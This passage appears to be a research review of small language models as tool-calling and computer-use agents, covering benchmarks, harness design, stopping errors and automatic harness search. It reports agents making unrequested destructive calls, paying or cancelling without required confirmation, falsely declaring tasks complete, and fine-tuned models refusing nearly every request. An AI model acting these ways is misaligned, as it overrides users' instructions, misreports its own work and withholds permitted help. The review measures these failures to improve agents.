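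Format greatly affects some models' scores, and a harness that expects the wrong one can make a usable model appear unusable. On non-live requests, Phi-4 Mini scored 9.5% in native format and 77.4% with the new method. In the CAREFUL-Bench runs, it scored zero on multi-turn tasks because the benchmark's software could not find any calls in its output.

To fit a model on a user's machine, developers often quantize it, which means storing its parameters at lower precision. At about 4 bits per parameter instead of 16, Qwen3-4B needs 2.5 gigabytes of memory rather than 8. Taheri and colleagues found that quantization lowered Qwen3-4B's score by only 0.6 points with reasoning on, but lowered the score of Gemma-3 4B, which does not reason, by 21.5. They suggest that reasoning compensates for the lost precision. The smallest Qwen model's results fit that explanation, since it lost 7 points with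 reasoning and 45 without. But the three larger Qwen models lost at most 2.3 points even with reasoning off, so much of the contrast may come from other differences between the Qwen and Gemma families.

The study shows that reasoning helps a small model choose a function and fill in its arguments. Because all of these requests need a call, the study does not test whether reasoning helps the model decide not to call.

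### What happens as the tool list grows

On BFCL, requests with several functions to choose from are barely harder than requests with one. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 95.5% on simple Python requests, which have one function, and 94.5% on requests with several. Computer-use agents often have far more tools than these requests do, though, and many of those tools resemble one another.

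Singla, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWeave*, tested a filter that shortens the list of tools before the model sees it. It matches the needs expressed in a request with the tools' descriptions and capabilities. They tested it on 48 BFCL tasks, each with a set of 16 tools, using Hammer2.1-1.5b, a 1.5-billion-parameter model built for tool calling. They kept the model and its settings the same throughout.

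| Tools shown to the model | Average number | Tasks solved | Tasks that kept all of their original tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 0 of 48 | 100% |
| Random selection | 8 | 0 of 48 | 10% |
| Most similar in meaning to the request | 8 | 0 of 48 | 67% |
| AgentWeave's selection | 4.8 | 6 of 48 | 54% |

The result just reaches conventional statistical significance (*p* = 0.031). With five successes instead of six, *p* would have been 0.063. The 95% interval for the improvement is about 4 to 23 percentage points. In an earlier pilot on 12 other tasks, AgentWeave solved two and the alternatives solved none, which is consistent with this result but adds little evidence.

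Even if the improvement is real, its cause is unclear. AgentWeave showed the model fewer tools than the other two filters did, so the improvement could come from the shorter list rather than from a better choice of tools. A fairer test would have every filter show the model the same number of tools.

The zero scores are also suspicious, because the model failed every time with all 16 tools even though the right function was always present and the prompt averaged only about 2,600 tokens. Something other than the length of the tool list, such as the format of the calls, may have caused many of the failures. Singla and colleagues limit their conclusion to this one model and setting, and note that the model still failed on seven out of eight tasks.

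The experiment therefore gives developers a reason to test shorter lists, but it cannot tell them how many tools a small model can handle. That would take a series of lists of different lengths, with the same tasks and with distractors of similar difficulty. (Long lists also cost tokens, and automatic searches for better harnesses have arrived at tool filtering too; both come up in later sections.)

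### Whether to call, ask or decline

*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* describes another model that, like the home-automation model that always returned an empty list, scored well on declining because it hardly ever acted. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model specialised in mathematical proofs, correctly made no call on 95.8% of the irrelevance items but got only 9.0% right when it had to choose a function. After a little further training on agent data, its score on choosing a function rose to 92.5%, while its score on the irrelevance items fell to 21.7%. The model had gone from almost never calling a function to almost always calling one, and neither version was good at judging whether a call was needed.

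Kovalenko and Redchych saw a similar swing in their training study. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on simulated office tasks mixed with public examples of tool use.

| Training data | Non-live calls right | Declines when no function fits |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| Public examples as published | 31.4% | 95.8% |
| Refusal templates removed | 84.8% | 75.0% |
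| Refusals of near-miss tools added | 86.7% | 89.6% |

The stock refusals in the public examples taught the model to refuse almost everything. With them removed, it called tools again, but too readily. The last recipe worked best because it trained the model to decline when the available tools were close to the request but did not fit. A developer can thus improve a model's judgment about when to decline without worsening its judgment about when to call a tool.

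That recipe had a different drawback. The researchers also tested the models on 547 shopping tasks with unfamiliar tools, where the system prompt told them to confirm any irreversible action. The original model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 7 times, the version with refusals removed 24 times, and the near-miss version 64 times. Declining an unsuitable tool and pausing before a payment seem to be separate skills, so a good irrelevance score is poor evidence that a model will ask for confirmation before paying.

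In one kind of office task, two contacts shared a name and the model should have asked which one the user meant. The original model and every fine-tuned version scored 0%. One fine-tuned version invited the wrong person to a meeting in 22 of 45 tasks, despite instructions to ask when information was missing. The original model also had the opposite problem. When users asked it to cancel an event and said there was no need to check with them, it succeeded only 32% of the time, compared with 96% after fine-tuning.

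*CAREFUL-Bench* adds large models to the comparison. Kovalenko and Redchych replayed BFCL conversations and counted destructive calls that the reference solution did not make. They then calculated a second score, which fails a conversation if it contains such a call or a harmful repeat, such as sending the same message twice. These are results for the 200 base conversations:

| Model | Official score | Score without unrequested destructive calls or repeated writes | Unrequested destructive calls | Turns with a question instead of a call |
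|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 62.5% | 48 | 0 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5% | 68.5% | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 17 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 24 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 46.5% | 30 | 28 |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 24.0% | 23.0% | 77 | 0 |

The xLAM models, which specialise in tool calling, did very well for their size. But the 8-billion-parameter model beat Claude Sonnet 5.5 only when unrequested actions were not penalised. On the second score, which penalised them, Sonnet scored higher in all four versions of the test.

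Small models were most dangerous when they lacked the right tool. In the 200 conversations with a missing function, Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 unrequested destructive calls and xLAM-2-3B made 129, often because they used a destructive function in place of the missing one. In the hotel example, a model making this mistake would email a guessed address because it had no chat tool. Neither model asked any questions in these conversations.

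The exact counts depend on which functions qualify as destructive. Four annotators, two of them language models, labelled the functions, and a function counts as destructive if any of them labelled it so. Using one annotator's labels alone would cut Qwen3-8B's total across all four versions from 256 to 97, but the order of the models would barely change.

The researchers then reran some of the models with a simulated user who could answer questions. Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from 49.1% to 53.5% on average across the four versions. The xLAM models did not improve, because they asked almost no questions. Qwen3-8B asked often but did not improve overall. After 38 "yes" answers, it made the approved call 11 times and no call 15 times. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made no call after 110 of the 143 approvals it received, although many of its "questions" were reports of failure or closing offers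 of help. A small model can therefore fail at a handoff even when the user responds correctly, because it does not resume the task.

When the models asked questions, they hardly ever asked for permission. Of 712 conversations that needed a destructive action, Haiku completed 6 with every such action confirmed, Llama-xLAM-2-8B completed 1, and the other small models completed none. These low counts are weaker evidence of bad judgment than the unrequested calls, because BFCL's users explicitly ask for the destructive actions and supply the details. Under the scheme in the Fara-1.5 report, an agent with authorisation and complete information should go ahead, so asking again would often be a false deferral.

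MCP lets developers label tools as read-only or destructive, but these labels did not help. The researchers added them to the tool descriptions for eight models without instructing the models to use them. Accuracy did not change measurably for any model. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for the other five, including by 18% for Qwen3-8B and 27% for the 7-billion-parameter Falcon3. An explicit instruction might work better. A harness can also read the labels itself and use a hook to stop a destructive call.

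### Choosing between the screen and a tool

A computer-use agent can often do the same task either through an app's screen or by running a command. For example, it can set an alarm by tapping through the clock app or with a single command. BFCL has no screens, so it cannot test this choice.

*PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) presents a harness for agents on Android phones and a benchmark for it. The agent can operate apps through the screen, run commands on the device, or call tools for services such as email and web search. The harness favours commands and tools where they are reliable and passes screen work to a dedicated model. The benchmark leaves the choice of route to the agent and checks the outcome, for example whether an email reached the right person.

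The most informative comparison uses the same model, Seed2.0-Pro, with and without the harness on 124 tasks:

| Type of task | Tasks | Seed2.0-Pro alone | Seed2.0-Pro in PhoneHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device settings and functions | 30 | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| One app, through the screen | 30 | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| Phone work that also needs tools | 35 | 28.6% | 74.3% |
| Several apps | 29 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
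| All | 124 | 62.1% | 75.0% |

With the harness, the model solved 16 more of the tasks that needed tools and 4 more that involved device functions, but 4 fewer that involved a single app. Much of the improvement probably comes from access to tools, since the model alone had only the screen. MobileClaw, another harness with access to tools, solved 48.6% of the tasks that needed them and 62.1% overall. Access alone is therefore not enough, although the gap between the two harnesses could also come from differences other than tool selection.

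The loss on single-app tasks shows that adding routes does not always help. When the screen is the only sensible route, an extra layer that plans and delegates can hinder the agent. The agent inside the harness averaged 25 steps on these tasks, compared with 21 for the model alone.

The choice of orchestrator mattered more than the choice of screen model. With the harness and the screen model unchanged, replacing HY3-preview with DeepSeek V4 flash as orchestrator raised the pass rate from 57.3% to 74.8%. Replacing the screen model changed the pass rate by 1 to 6 points. This suggests that developers who can use only one stronger model should make it the orchestrator, which chooses the route. However, the paper gives no parameter counts, so its results do not show how well a small orchestrator would perform.

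PhoneHarness also has 30 safety tasks, on which different pairs of models refused a dangerous action 80% to 90% of the time. HY3-preview was the orchestrator that refused most often, but it was also the worse of the two at completing tasks. It may refuse more because it is more hesitant in general, and refusal rates alone cannot rule that out.

The Qwen scores are indirect evidence that BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, can be misleading when choosing a computer-use model small enough to run locally. Qwen3.5-9B scores 16 points higher than Qwen3.5-4B on BFCL, but the smaller model is marginally ahead on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks (58.6% to 57.8%). Qwen3.5-9B also comes within about 2 points of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on BFCL, but scores 41.8% to Kimi's 63.3% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests desktop tasks.

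### Whether size matters less than correct arguments

In their survey, Sharma and Mehta claim that accuracy in tool use depends more on correct arguments and strict adherence to the schema than on the number of parameters. This is partly true by definition, since a call with wrong arguments counts as inaccurate. They support the claim with citations, but their one table comparing small and large models contains placeholder values, marked "representative (fill with your measurements)".

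A well-trained small model can beat a larger one, so parameter count is a poor guide to performance across model families and generations. The 3-billion-parameter xLAM model beats the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 by 20 points on BFCL's base conversations. On BFCL V4 as a whole, Qwen3.5-9B scores 66.1, while Qwen3-Next, an older model with 80 billion parameters, scores 49.7.

Within a family, larger models still score higher, especially on longer tasks. On multi-turn conversations, Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters averaged 4.6%, 13.5% and 41.4%, and the xLAM models of 3 and 8 billion averaged 58.1% and 70.1%. Scores on single calls level off at a much smaller size. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B were less than a point apart on non-live requests.

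Schema adherence explains little of this. In Verma's tests, Llama and Mistral always produced well-formed calls but chose the wrong function or arguments almost half the time. A harness can enforce the schema for a model of any size, which removes one disadvantage of small models. Choosing the right values, keeping track of earlier results and deciding when to call a tool are harder problems that remain.

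### From single calls to long runs

BFCL's base conversations need 5.7 calls on average. Qwen3-32B is right 96.0% of the time when choosing among functions in a single-call test. If it got each call in a conversation right with that probability, and the calls were independent, it would complete about 79% of the conversations. It completed 63.5%, which corresponds to about 92% per call. A lower rate is expected because later calls depend on the results of earlier ones. The relative difference in completion grows with the number of calls. Over 50 calls, 96% per call would give a 13% chance of success, and 92% would give under 2%.

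Single-call tests also miss everything an agent does after the first call, including loops, forgotten results and tasks abandoned halfway. In the multi-turn runs, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon3 model repeated actions that had already succeeded, such as sending or creating something, 71 times. The 3-billion-parameter version made 334 unnecessary repeat reads, and Granite-3.2-8B made no call in 120 turns that needed one.

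One run per task is not enough either. When Kovalenko and Redchych compared runs of the same open model under conditions that made no real difference, between 22 and 147 of the 800 conversations changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Results changed most for Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before each call. Nearly a fifth of its individual results could change while its average stayed almost constant.

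Even BFCL's multi-turn tasks only partly test the termination signal. The script supplies the next user message as soon as the model stops calling tools, so a model that stops too early fails the turn. But a model that continues too long can still pass if its extra calls leave the final state unchanged. For most of the models, those extra steps accounted for 2% to 28% of the text they had to read.

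## Analyses of runs that stop too early or never stop

The last handoff of a run returns control to the user. An agent can make this handoff before the task is done, or keep going when it should have stopped. Researchers study both errors by examining records of whole runs and harness code.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max stopped work on a research project after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis but no experiment code. It announced that it was stopping and was "Ready for your next instruction", and the run scored zero. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents for blind users, gives an example of an agent that did not stop when its task was complete. After creating a new sheet in Excel, the agent never emitted the "done" signal and kept activating the new-sheet control, which created more sheets.

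### Formal conditions for the two errors

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, define ten kinds of agent failure as conditions on the record of a run. A run shows premature termination if

¬goalMet(*output*<sub>last</sub>, endReq(*H*)).

Here *H* is the conversation history, endReq extracts the requirements for ending the run, and goalMet is true if the last output satisfies them. A run shows missed termination if

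∃ *n<sub>f</sub>* ∈ *N*<sub>output</sub> : |*N*<sub>post</sub>| > 0 ∧ continued(*n<sub>f</sub>*, *N*<sub>post</sub>),

which means that the agent gave its final answer at step *n<sub>f</sub>* and then took further steps, *N*<sub>post</sub>. A separate condition covers loops, in which one stretch of steps repeats the stretch before it without any progress. A language model judges whether goalMet, continued and the loop test are true, so the conditions are only as reliable as that model.

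The conditions don't quite match their names. The condition for premature termination depends only on the last output, so it also covers runs that gave a wrong answer or were cut off by a step limit. The condition for missed termination requires a final answer, which the Excel agent never gave, so its run would count as a loop instead.

Bi and colleagues created 303 failed runs by inserting failures of all ten kinds, in roughly equal numbers, into successful runs of three agents (OpenManus, OWL and Mini SWE Agent), so the study can't show how often stopping errors occur in practice. They report results for their detector, AgentScope, on all ten kinds together, with no separate figures for stopping errors. AgentScope found the exact step where the failure occurred in 28% to 35% of runs and named the right kind of failure in 42% to 46%. A simpler method, in which a model reads the whole run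 at once, found the step in 2% to 4% and the kind in 18% to 21%. AgentScope is still wrong too often for a harness to end runs based on its output alone. It also took between 25 and 750 seconds per run, and checking for loops took the most time.

### Loops that no limit covers

Every agent runs in a loop, because the harness has to keep calling the model until the task ends. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a loop as a failure if the output of a model or tool can keep it going, each pass makes costly calls or adds to stored data, and it has no strong bound. A turn limit or a timeout counts as a strong bound, but an exit that depends on what the model writes does not.

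Their main example comes from bisheng, an open-source project, in the code that calls models made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Simplified, it reads:

```python
finish_reason = None
while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
    result = call_model(messages)
    finish_reason = result.finish_reason
    for call in result.tool_calls:
        if call.name == "$web_search":
            messages.append(result.message)
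            messages.append(tool_message(call))
        else:
            break
return result
```

If the model returns text, `finish_reason` changes and the loop ends. If it calls the web search tool, the code adds two messages to the history and runs the model again. The loop therefore continues for as long as the model keeps calling for searches, and each run costs more than the last because the history has grown. The `break` exits only the inner loop, so if the model calls a different tool first, the code runs the model again with exactly the same messages.

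A cap on the number of passes would fix this, but only if it covers the right loop. For example, a turn limit inside one agent does not stop an outer loop that keeps restarting that agent.

Hou and colleagues built a program that looks for such loops by analysing code without running it. They scanned 6,549 Python agent projects on GitHub. The program reported 74 loops, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9%. The other six loops had a limit that the program did not detect. Two other methods found seven loops that the program had missed, but the researchers tried them on only 264 of the projects, so the total number of missed loops is unknown.

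The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those scanned. This figure doesn't measure how often agents get stuck in practice, because a loop that could run forever may almost always end after one or two passes.

The most common pattern, in 17 of the 68 cases, was a retry with no limit. One project keeps asking the model for a plan until it can parse the reply. Another, a virtual assistant published by Nvidia, responds to an empty reply by adding "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calling the model again. Such loops are nearly harmless if each retry is independent of the last. At Qwen3-8B's rate of well-formed calls in Verma's tests, three failures in a row would happen about 0.4% of the time. But if the model keeps repeating the same malformed reply, the loop never ends. A harness that works well with a large model could therefore hang when a developer swaps in a small one.

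### How failed runs end

*DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that span several devices: Android phones, Linux desktops and a simulated smart home. In one task, for example, the agent reads a verification code on one phone and a contact on another, then fills in a form in a desktop browser. The study tested four large models directly, and also tested GPT-5.5 in UFO³, a harness that divides each task among the devices. Each run could take at most 50 steps.

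No system completed more than 12.5% of the tasks. Of the failed runs, 41.7% ran out of steps or time. In the other 58.3%, the agent wrongly declared the task complete.

| System | Tasks completed | Failed runs that used up the budget | Failed runs with a false claim of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.0% | 38.1% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.5% | 39.1% | 60.9% |
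| UFO³ (with GPT-5.5) | 12.5% | 44.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 9.5% | 61.9% | 38.1% |

GPT-5.5 completed about the same share of tasks with the UFO³ harness as without it, but more of its failures came from running out of budget and fewer from false claims. The two set-ups also differed in their prompts and in how they recorded the history, so UFO³'s planning may not have caused the change.

The researchers assigned each failed run one main cause. In 44.6% of the runs that used up their budget, the agent never found information it needed. In a typical case, it kept switching between calendar views without reaching the one that showed the right time. In another 34.9%, the agent had the information but could not complete the action, often because it was stuck in a dialog for creating or saving a file. In the remaining 20.5%, the agent met an explicit error and failed to recover, usually after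 trying almost the same action again.

In 45.1% of the false claims of completion, the agent had produced a result but got it wrong, such as a file with missing fields. In 25.7%, the agent had worked on all the relevant devices but left requirements unmet on at least two. In the rest, the agent skipped part of the task, put the result in the wrong place, or never checked that a save or send had worked. This last mistake accounted for 19.7% of GPT-5.5's false claims.

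These two endings cover every failed run, so none counts as ending with the agent reporting that it was stuck, which would often have been the best handoff available. Agents in APIFlow-Bench also rarely reported being stuck.

Small models also either stop too early or fail to stop. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) ran three of them on 361 tasks from the desktop benchmark OSWorld. With a limit of 50 steps, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B reached the limit on 135 tasks on average and falsely declared success on 97. With a limit of 100 steps, OpenCUA-7B reached the limit on only 19 tasks and falsely declared success on 241. Small models differ so much that a developer has to find out which error a model tends to make before choosing a remedy.

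False claims of success may be common partly because models are poor at judging whether they have succeeded. In *DeployBench* (2026), where agents set up software from research papers, the agent itself ended 102 of the 181 failed runs, and it reported success in 60 of those 102. Many agents had run a check first, but it tested the wrong thing or was weaker than the benchmark's check. GPT-5.4-Mini ended 42 of its 47 failed runs itself, compared with 5 of 27 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

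*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measured the ability to recognize a successful attempt separately from the ability to do the task. The researchers had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each of 100 terminal tasks 32 times, then asked several models to pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded for each task.

| Who picks the attempt | Picked attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% |
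| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (744 billion parameters) | 64.6% |
| Perfect choice | 85.0% |

On one task from a second, harder benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded only once in 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes. The small models' failed runs also contained more repeated steps than those of the large model, GLM-5.2. However, in its failed runs, GLM-5.2 continued past a sensible stopping point about as often as the small models did.

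### Work after the task is done

An agent can also finish a task without detecting that it has. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured this in coding agents. They saved the agent's code changes after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version to find when the code first became correct.

In successful runs on Python tasks, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B took a median of 35% of its steps after its first correct version, compared with 36% for GPT-6 Luna, 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 60% for Laguna-XS.2. The small models were not consistently slower to stop than the commercial ones.

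Some of these extra steps were useful, since the agents could not see the hidden tests and spent 48% to 63% of the steps checking their work. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent kept editing and ended with code that failed. A computer-use agent that carries on after finishing its task may do more harm, as with the second hotel room in the earlier example.

### What each remedy trades

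Developers have several ways to make runs end at the right time. Each reduces one error but can increase another.

| Remedy | Error it reduces | Error it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit | Running forever | Cutting off a run that was working |
| Detecting repeated calls | Loops | Blocking repetition that the task needs, or a false claim of completion |
| Required termination signal | Ending the run by accident | Carrying on because the model never sends the signal |
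| Outside check of completion | False claims of completion | Carrying on after the task is done, or running out of steps |

**Step limits.** A step limit is the only one of these remedies that guarantees that a run will end. The right limit depends on the task. When Lee and Choi raised the limit from 50 to 100 steps, success rose by 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points for the two Qwen models and fell by 1.2 points for OpenCUA-7B, all within the normal variation between runs. On those tasks, the 50-step limit was cutting off very little useful work. But Laguna-XS.2's successful runs on Python tasks had a median length of 95 steps, so a limit of 50 would have interrupted most of them.

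The outcome also depends on what the harness does at the step limit. Half of those Laguna runs had correct code by step 38. Many of them would have passed under a harness that kept the code as it stood at step 50, and failed under one that discarded unfinished runs. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), a test of agents that help patients get care, shows the agent how many actions it has left and lets it make one final `finish` call after the limit.

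Warnings can also help runs end with an answer. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) reports a test on 217 runs prone to looping, all with the same step limit. Without warnings, 14.7% of runs returned no answer. When the harness began warning the agent after 65% of the budget had been used, every run returned an answer, and accuracy rose from 35.0% to 43.8%. The harness used large models, and small models might not respond to warnings as well.

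**Detecting repeated calls.** In *DeLoop* (2026), Qwen3-8B failed 85% of the runs that contained a loop and 68% of those that did not. But a hard task can cause both the loop and the failure, in which case breaking the loop would not prevent the failure. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) supports this reading. Preventing a small model from writing the same call again cut exact repeats from 31% to 8% and the share of runs with loops from 29% to 12%, but the model did not complete more tasks. In 18% of its actions, the model wrote prose where the harness expected a call, which a ban on repeats does not fix.

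Telling a small model that it is looping doesn't help much either. After Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B received such a message, it repeated the exact action 61.5% of the time. Lee and Choi had more success when the harness asked the model for four alternative actions and removed those that continued the loop. This greatly reduced loops, although some of the rescued runs then ended in a false claim of completion. Their harness also asks the model to confirm that it is stuck before stepping in, since some repetition, such as scrolling down a long page, is legitimate. (A simpler anti-loop hook appears among the experiments that adapt the harness.)

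**Termination signals.** A required signal prevents the accidental endings that occur in Codex when a model only announces its next step. But a model that forgets the signal carries on, as the Excel agent did. In *Are We There Yet?*, stopping errors of all kinds occurred in 19.1% of the 2,148 attempts that completed only part of a task. A signal is also no evidence that the work is done: every false claim in *DevicesWorld* was a deliberate declaration. (MagenticBrain's termination signal comes up in the case reports.)

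The harness can check an agent's claim that it has finished the task before accepting it. Even a crude check might catch many false claims. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of embodied agents, the agents had made no progress in 65% to 88% of the cases where they falsely reported success.

Lee and Choi had the harness ask the model for four more proposed actions whenever it declared a task done, and accept the claim only if all four also declared it done. With OpenCUA-7B, this cut false claims of completion from 241 to 172 and raised success from 26.1% to 30.6%, but the number of runs that reached the step limit rose from 19 to 65. Requiring only a majority to agree changed little, because the model usually repeated its mistake when it was wrong about being finished.

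A second model call can also judge whether the task is done. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) ends a run only when a checklist of visible results is met and a separate judge approves. When Lee and Choi adapted the judge to Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and had the small model judge its own runs, success fell from 35.3% to 34.2%. After a rejection, the model again declared the task done 73.4% of the time.

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, replaced the judge with a fixed program. The agent has to list each required answer, the tool results that support it and the calculation that produced it. The program then checks the sources and repeats the calculation. Liu tested this method on questions about synthetic data and compared it with an existing stopping rule and with a language model that read the whole record. The agent had all the evidence it needed at the start of half the runs and lacked some of it at the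 start of the other half.

| Check | Stopped without enough evidence | Wrongly continued when finished | Ended with a supported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | 40 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 92 of 132 |
| Language model as judge | 18 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 64 of 132 |
| Fixed program | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 |

The language model made one error less often but the other more often, while the fixed program avoided both. However, the fixed program produced only five more supported answers than the existing rule. Most of the runs that would have stopped too early now ended without an accepted answer. This is still better for the user, who knows that the task is unfinished. The check used about 4,650 extra tokens per run. All of the agents used a large commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

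The program also needs someone to specify in advance exactly what the answer must contain. This is practical for a hotel booking, where the harness could require a confirmation number that appears in the booking tool's reply, but much harder for a request such as "tidy up my files". The program checks only that the answer follows from the recorded tool results, so if a tool returns false information, the agent can still stop with a wrong answer.

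## Experiments that adapt the harness to a small model

Each remedy for stopping errors changes one part of the harness. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) let an automatic search change any part of it. They gave small models routine business tasks, and a frontier model (one of the most capable available) then read the records of failed runs and rewrote the harness code. The small models' parameters never changed, so any improvement came from a harness that suited them better.

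### How the search works

The study used Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3-Coder 30B and Ministral 3 8B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. Each started with a generic harness, which had a simple prompt and the full set of tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as the editor, and one round of the search had three steps:

1. The search program picked one of the harnesses it had kept so far and ran the small model with it on a batch of training tasks.
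2. Gemini read the full records of those runs, the harness code and notes on earlier edits. It could then change the prompt, the tools, the hooks or the handling of the history, or create sub-agents for the main agent to delegate to.
3. The program checked that the new code worked and reran the same batch. If the score improved, it tried the harness on separate validation tasks and kept it if it beat earlier candidates.

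For each combination of task and small model, the researchers ran three searches, each with a $20 budget, and chose the harness with the best validation score. They then tested it on the 60% of task instances held out from the search.

Gemini 3 Flash was a cheaper editor, which allowed more rounds, but it produced worse harnesses. Full records worked better than summaries, which sometimes left out details that explained a failure. But a small model can do the editing if developers train it to. In *Harness-R1* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter editor trained by reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.5-9B's average success on three benchmarks from 44.3% to 53.6%.

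### Five kinds of failure

Yang and colleagues sort failures by the ability that the model lacked, so that each kind points to changes that might help.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Changes to the harness that can help |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The model picks the wrong tool or calls the right one incorrectly | Hide unneeded tools, simplify schemas, or combine a common series of calls into one tool |
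| Instruction following | It breaks a rule that the prompt states | Repeat the rule, or enforce it with a hook |
| Knowledge | It lacks a fact about the subject or the software | Put the fact in the prompt or build it into a tool |
| Long context | It forgets an instruction, overlooks a result or repeats a failed action | Shorten tool results, or summarise and prune the history |
| Planning | It cannot divide the goal into steps or revise its plan | Supply a fixed plan |

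These changes can also do harm, because adding instructions gives the model a longer prompt to follow and adding tools gives it more chances to pick the wrong one.

The researchers found that 81% of the finished harnesses addressed instruction-following failures, 81% knowledge failures, 62% tool-use failures and 33% long-context failures. Most harnesses (86%) added text to the prompt, 43% had new tools, and 29% filtered or otherwise managed the existing tools. These percentages describe what Gemini chose to edit, but not how much each edit contributed.

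*EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach to prompts, with a harness designed by hand. It used fixed rules to cut filler phrases, split long sentences and drop repetition, which shortened prompts by 57% on average. This produced a gain of 11.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The two results are compatible if small models benefit from facts and steps specific to the task but lose track of instructions in wordy prompts. Some of the searched harnesses addressed both needs by adding a plan and filtering the tool list.

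### Results on seven business tasks

The table shows the percentage of test tasks each small model got right with the generic harness and then with the adapted one.

| Task | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3-Coder 30B | Ministral 3 8B | Gemini 3.1 Pro, generic harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing attendance records | 91.7 → 95.7 | 23.7 → 73.7 | 0.2 → 63.3 | 96.5 |
| Approving budget requests | 75.0 → 98.3 | 61.0 → 79.3 | 28.8 → 53.7 | 97.3 |
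| Sending stock alerts | 5.0 → 58.9 | 9.4 → 96.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 86.7 |
| Detecting anomalies in sensor data | 5.0 → 99.4 | 1.1 → 93.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 98.9 |
| Writing tests for websites | 9.9 → 98.1 | 31.4 → 93.6 | 0.4 → 22.3 | 85.7 |
| Managing a shopping site in a browser | 1.1 → 45.6 | 1.1 → 24.4 | 5.6 → 5.6 | 76.7 |
| Restructuring code | 32.2 → 65.0 | 60.6 → 62.2 | 31.7 → 30.0 | 86.1 |
| Average | 31.4 → 80.2 | 26.9 → 74.8 | 9.5 → 25.0 | 89.7 |

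Gemma reached 89% of Gemini's average accuracy at 4% of the cost ($0.07 per run against $1.74). In five of the 21 pairings, the small model scored higher than Gemini.

However, Gemini used the generic harness throughout, so the study compares a small model with a tailored harness to a frontier model without one. This is useful to a company choosing between those two options, but it doesn't show how far apart the models would be if both had tailored harnesses. Gemini had room to improve on several tasks, and a shorter tool list might have made it cheaper too.

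The lowest starting scores reflect the generic harness more than the models. On anomaly detection, Gemma went from 5.0% to 99.4% after the search added a tool that returned database results in a more compact form, cut the list of more than 40 tools to seven, and explained the database's table-naming convention in the prompt. Gemma could already do the task, but a test with the generic harness alone would have made it look useless for the job.

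Yang and colleagues estimate that the savings repay the $20 search after 13 runs on average. Their estimate counts only one of the three searches for each pairing, so the true figure is closer to 40 runs. The figure varies widely between tasks. On budget approval, Gemini costs only 22 cents per run, so the savings would take about 100 runs to repay one search and 300 to repay all three.

### The browser task

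Managing the shopping site is the most similar of the seven tasks to general computer use. The agent had to look through the site's administration pages and return an exact answer. Gemma improved substantially but solved only 45.6% of the tasks, compared with 76.7% for Gemini. Qwen3-Coder reached 24.4%, and Ministral stayed at 5.6%.

The researchers took these tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, and kept only those that a frontier model could solve. This selection favours Gemini, although Gemini still failed nearly a quarter of its test runs. The test set had only 30 tasks, each run three times, so Gemma's score before the search was one success in 90 runs.

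Gemma was much cheaper per solved task, at about $0.36 against $2.62 for Gemini, including the cost of failed attempts. That saving depends on someone catching the wrong answers. Gemma was slower, taking 206 seconds per attempt against Gemini's 157.

A likely reason for the weaker results on websites is that the next step depends on what each page shows. The harness could often supply the whole procedure for office tasks in advance, but on a website the agent still had to work out the steps itself.

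### A worked case: budget approval

In the budget task, the agent collects equipment requests, looks up prices and budgets, and replies to each manager with the total cost. If a department would still exceed its budget after using its emergency reserve, the agent applies the company's policy for removing items and records the removals in a file.

With the generic harness, Gemma had to work out this procedure for itself and choose from a broad set of tools. It got 75.0% of the tasks right. After 23 rounds, the search had made three changes:

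- The prompt set out the procedure step by step, so Gemma no longer had to plan it.
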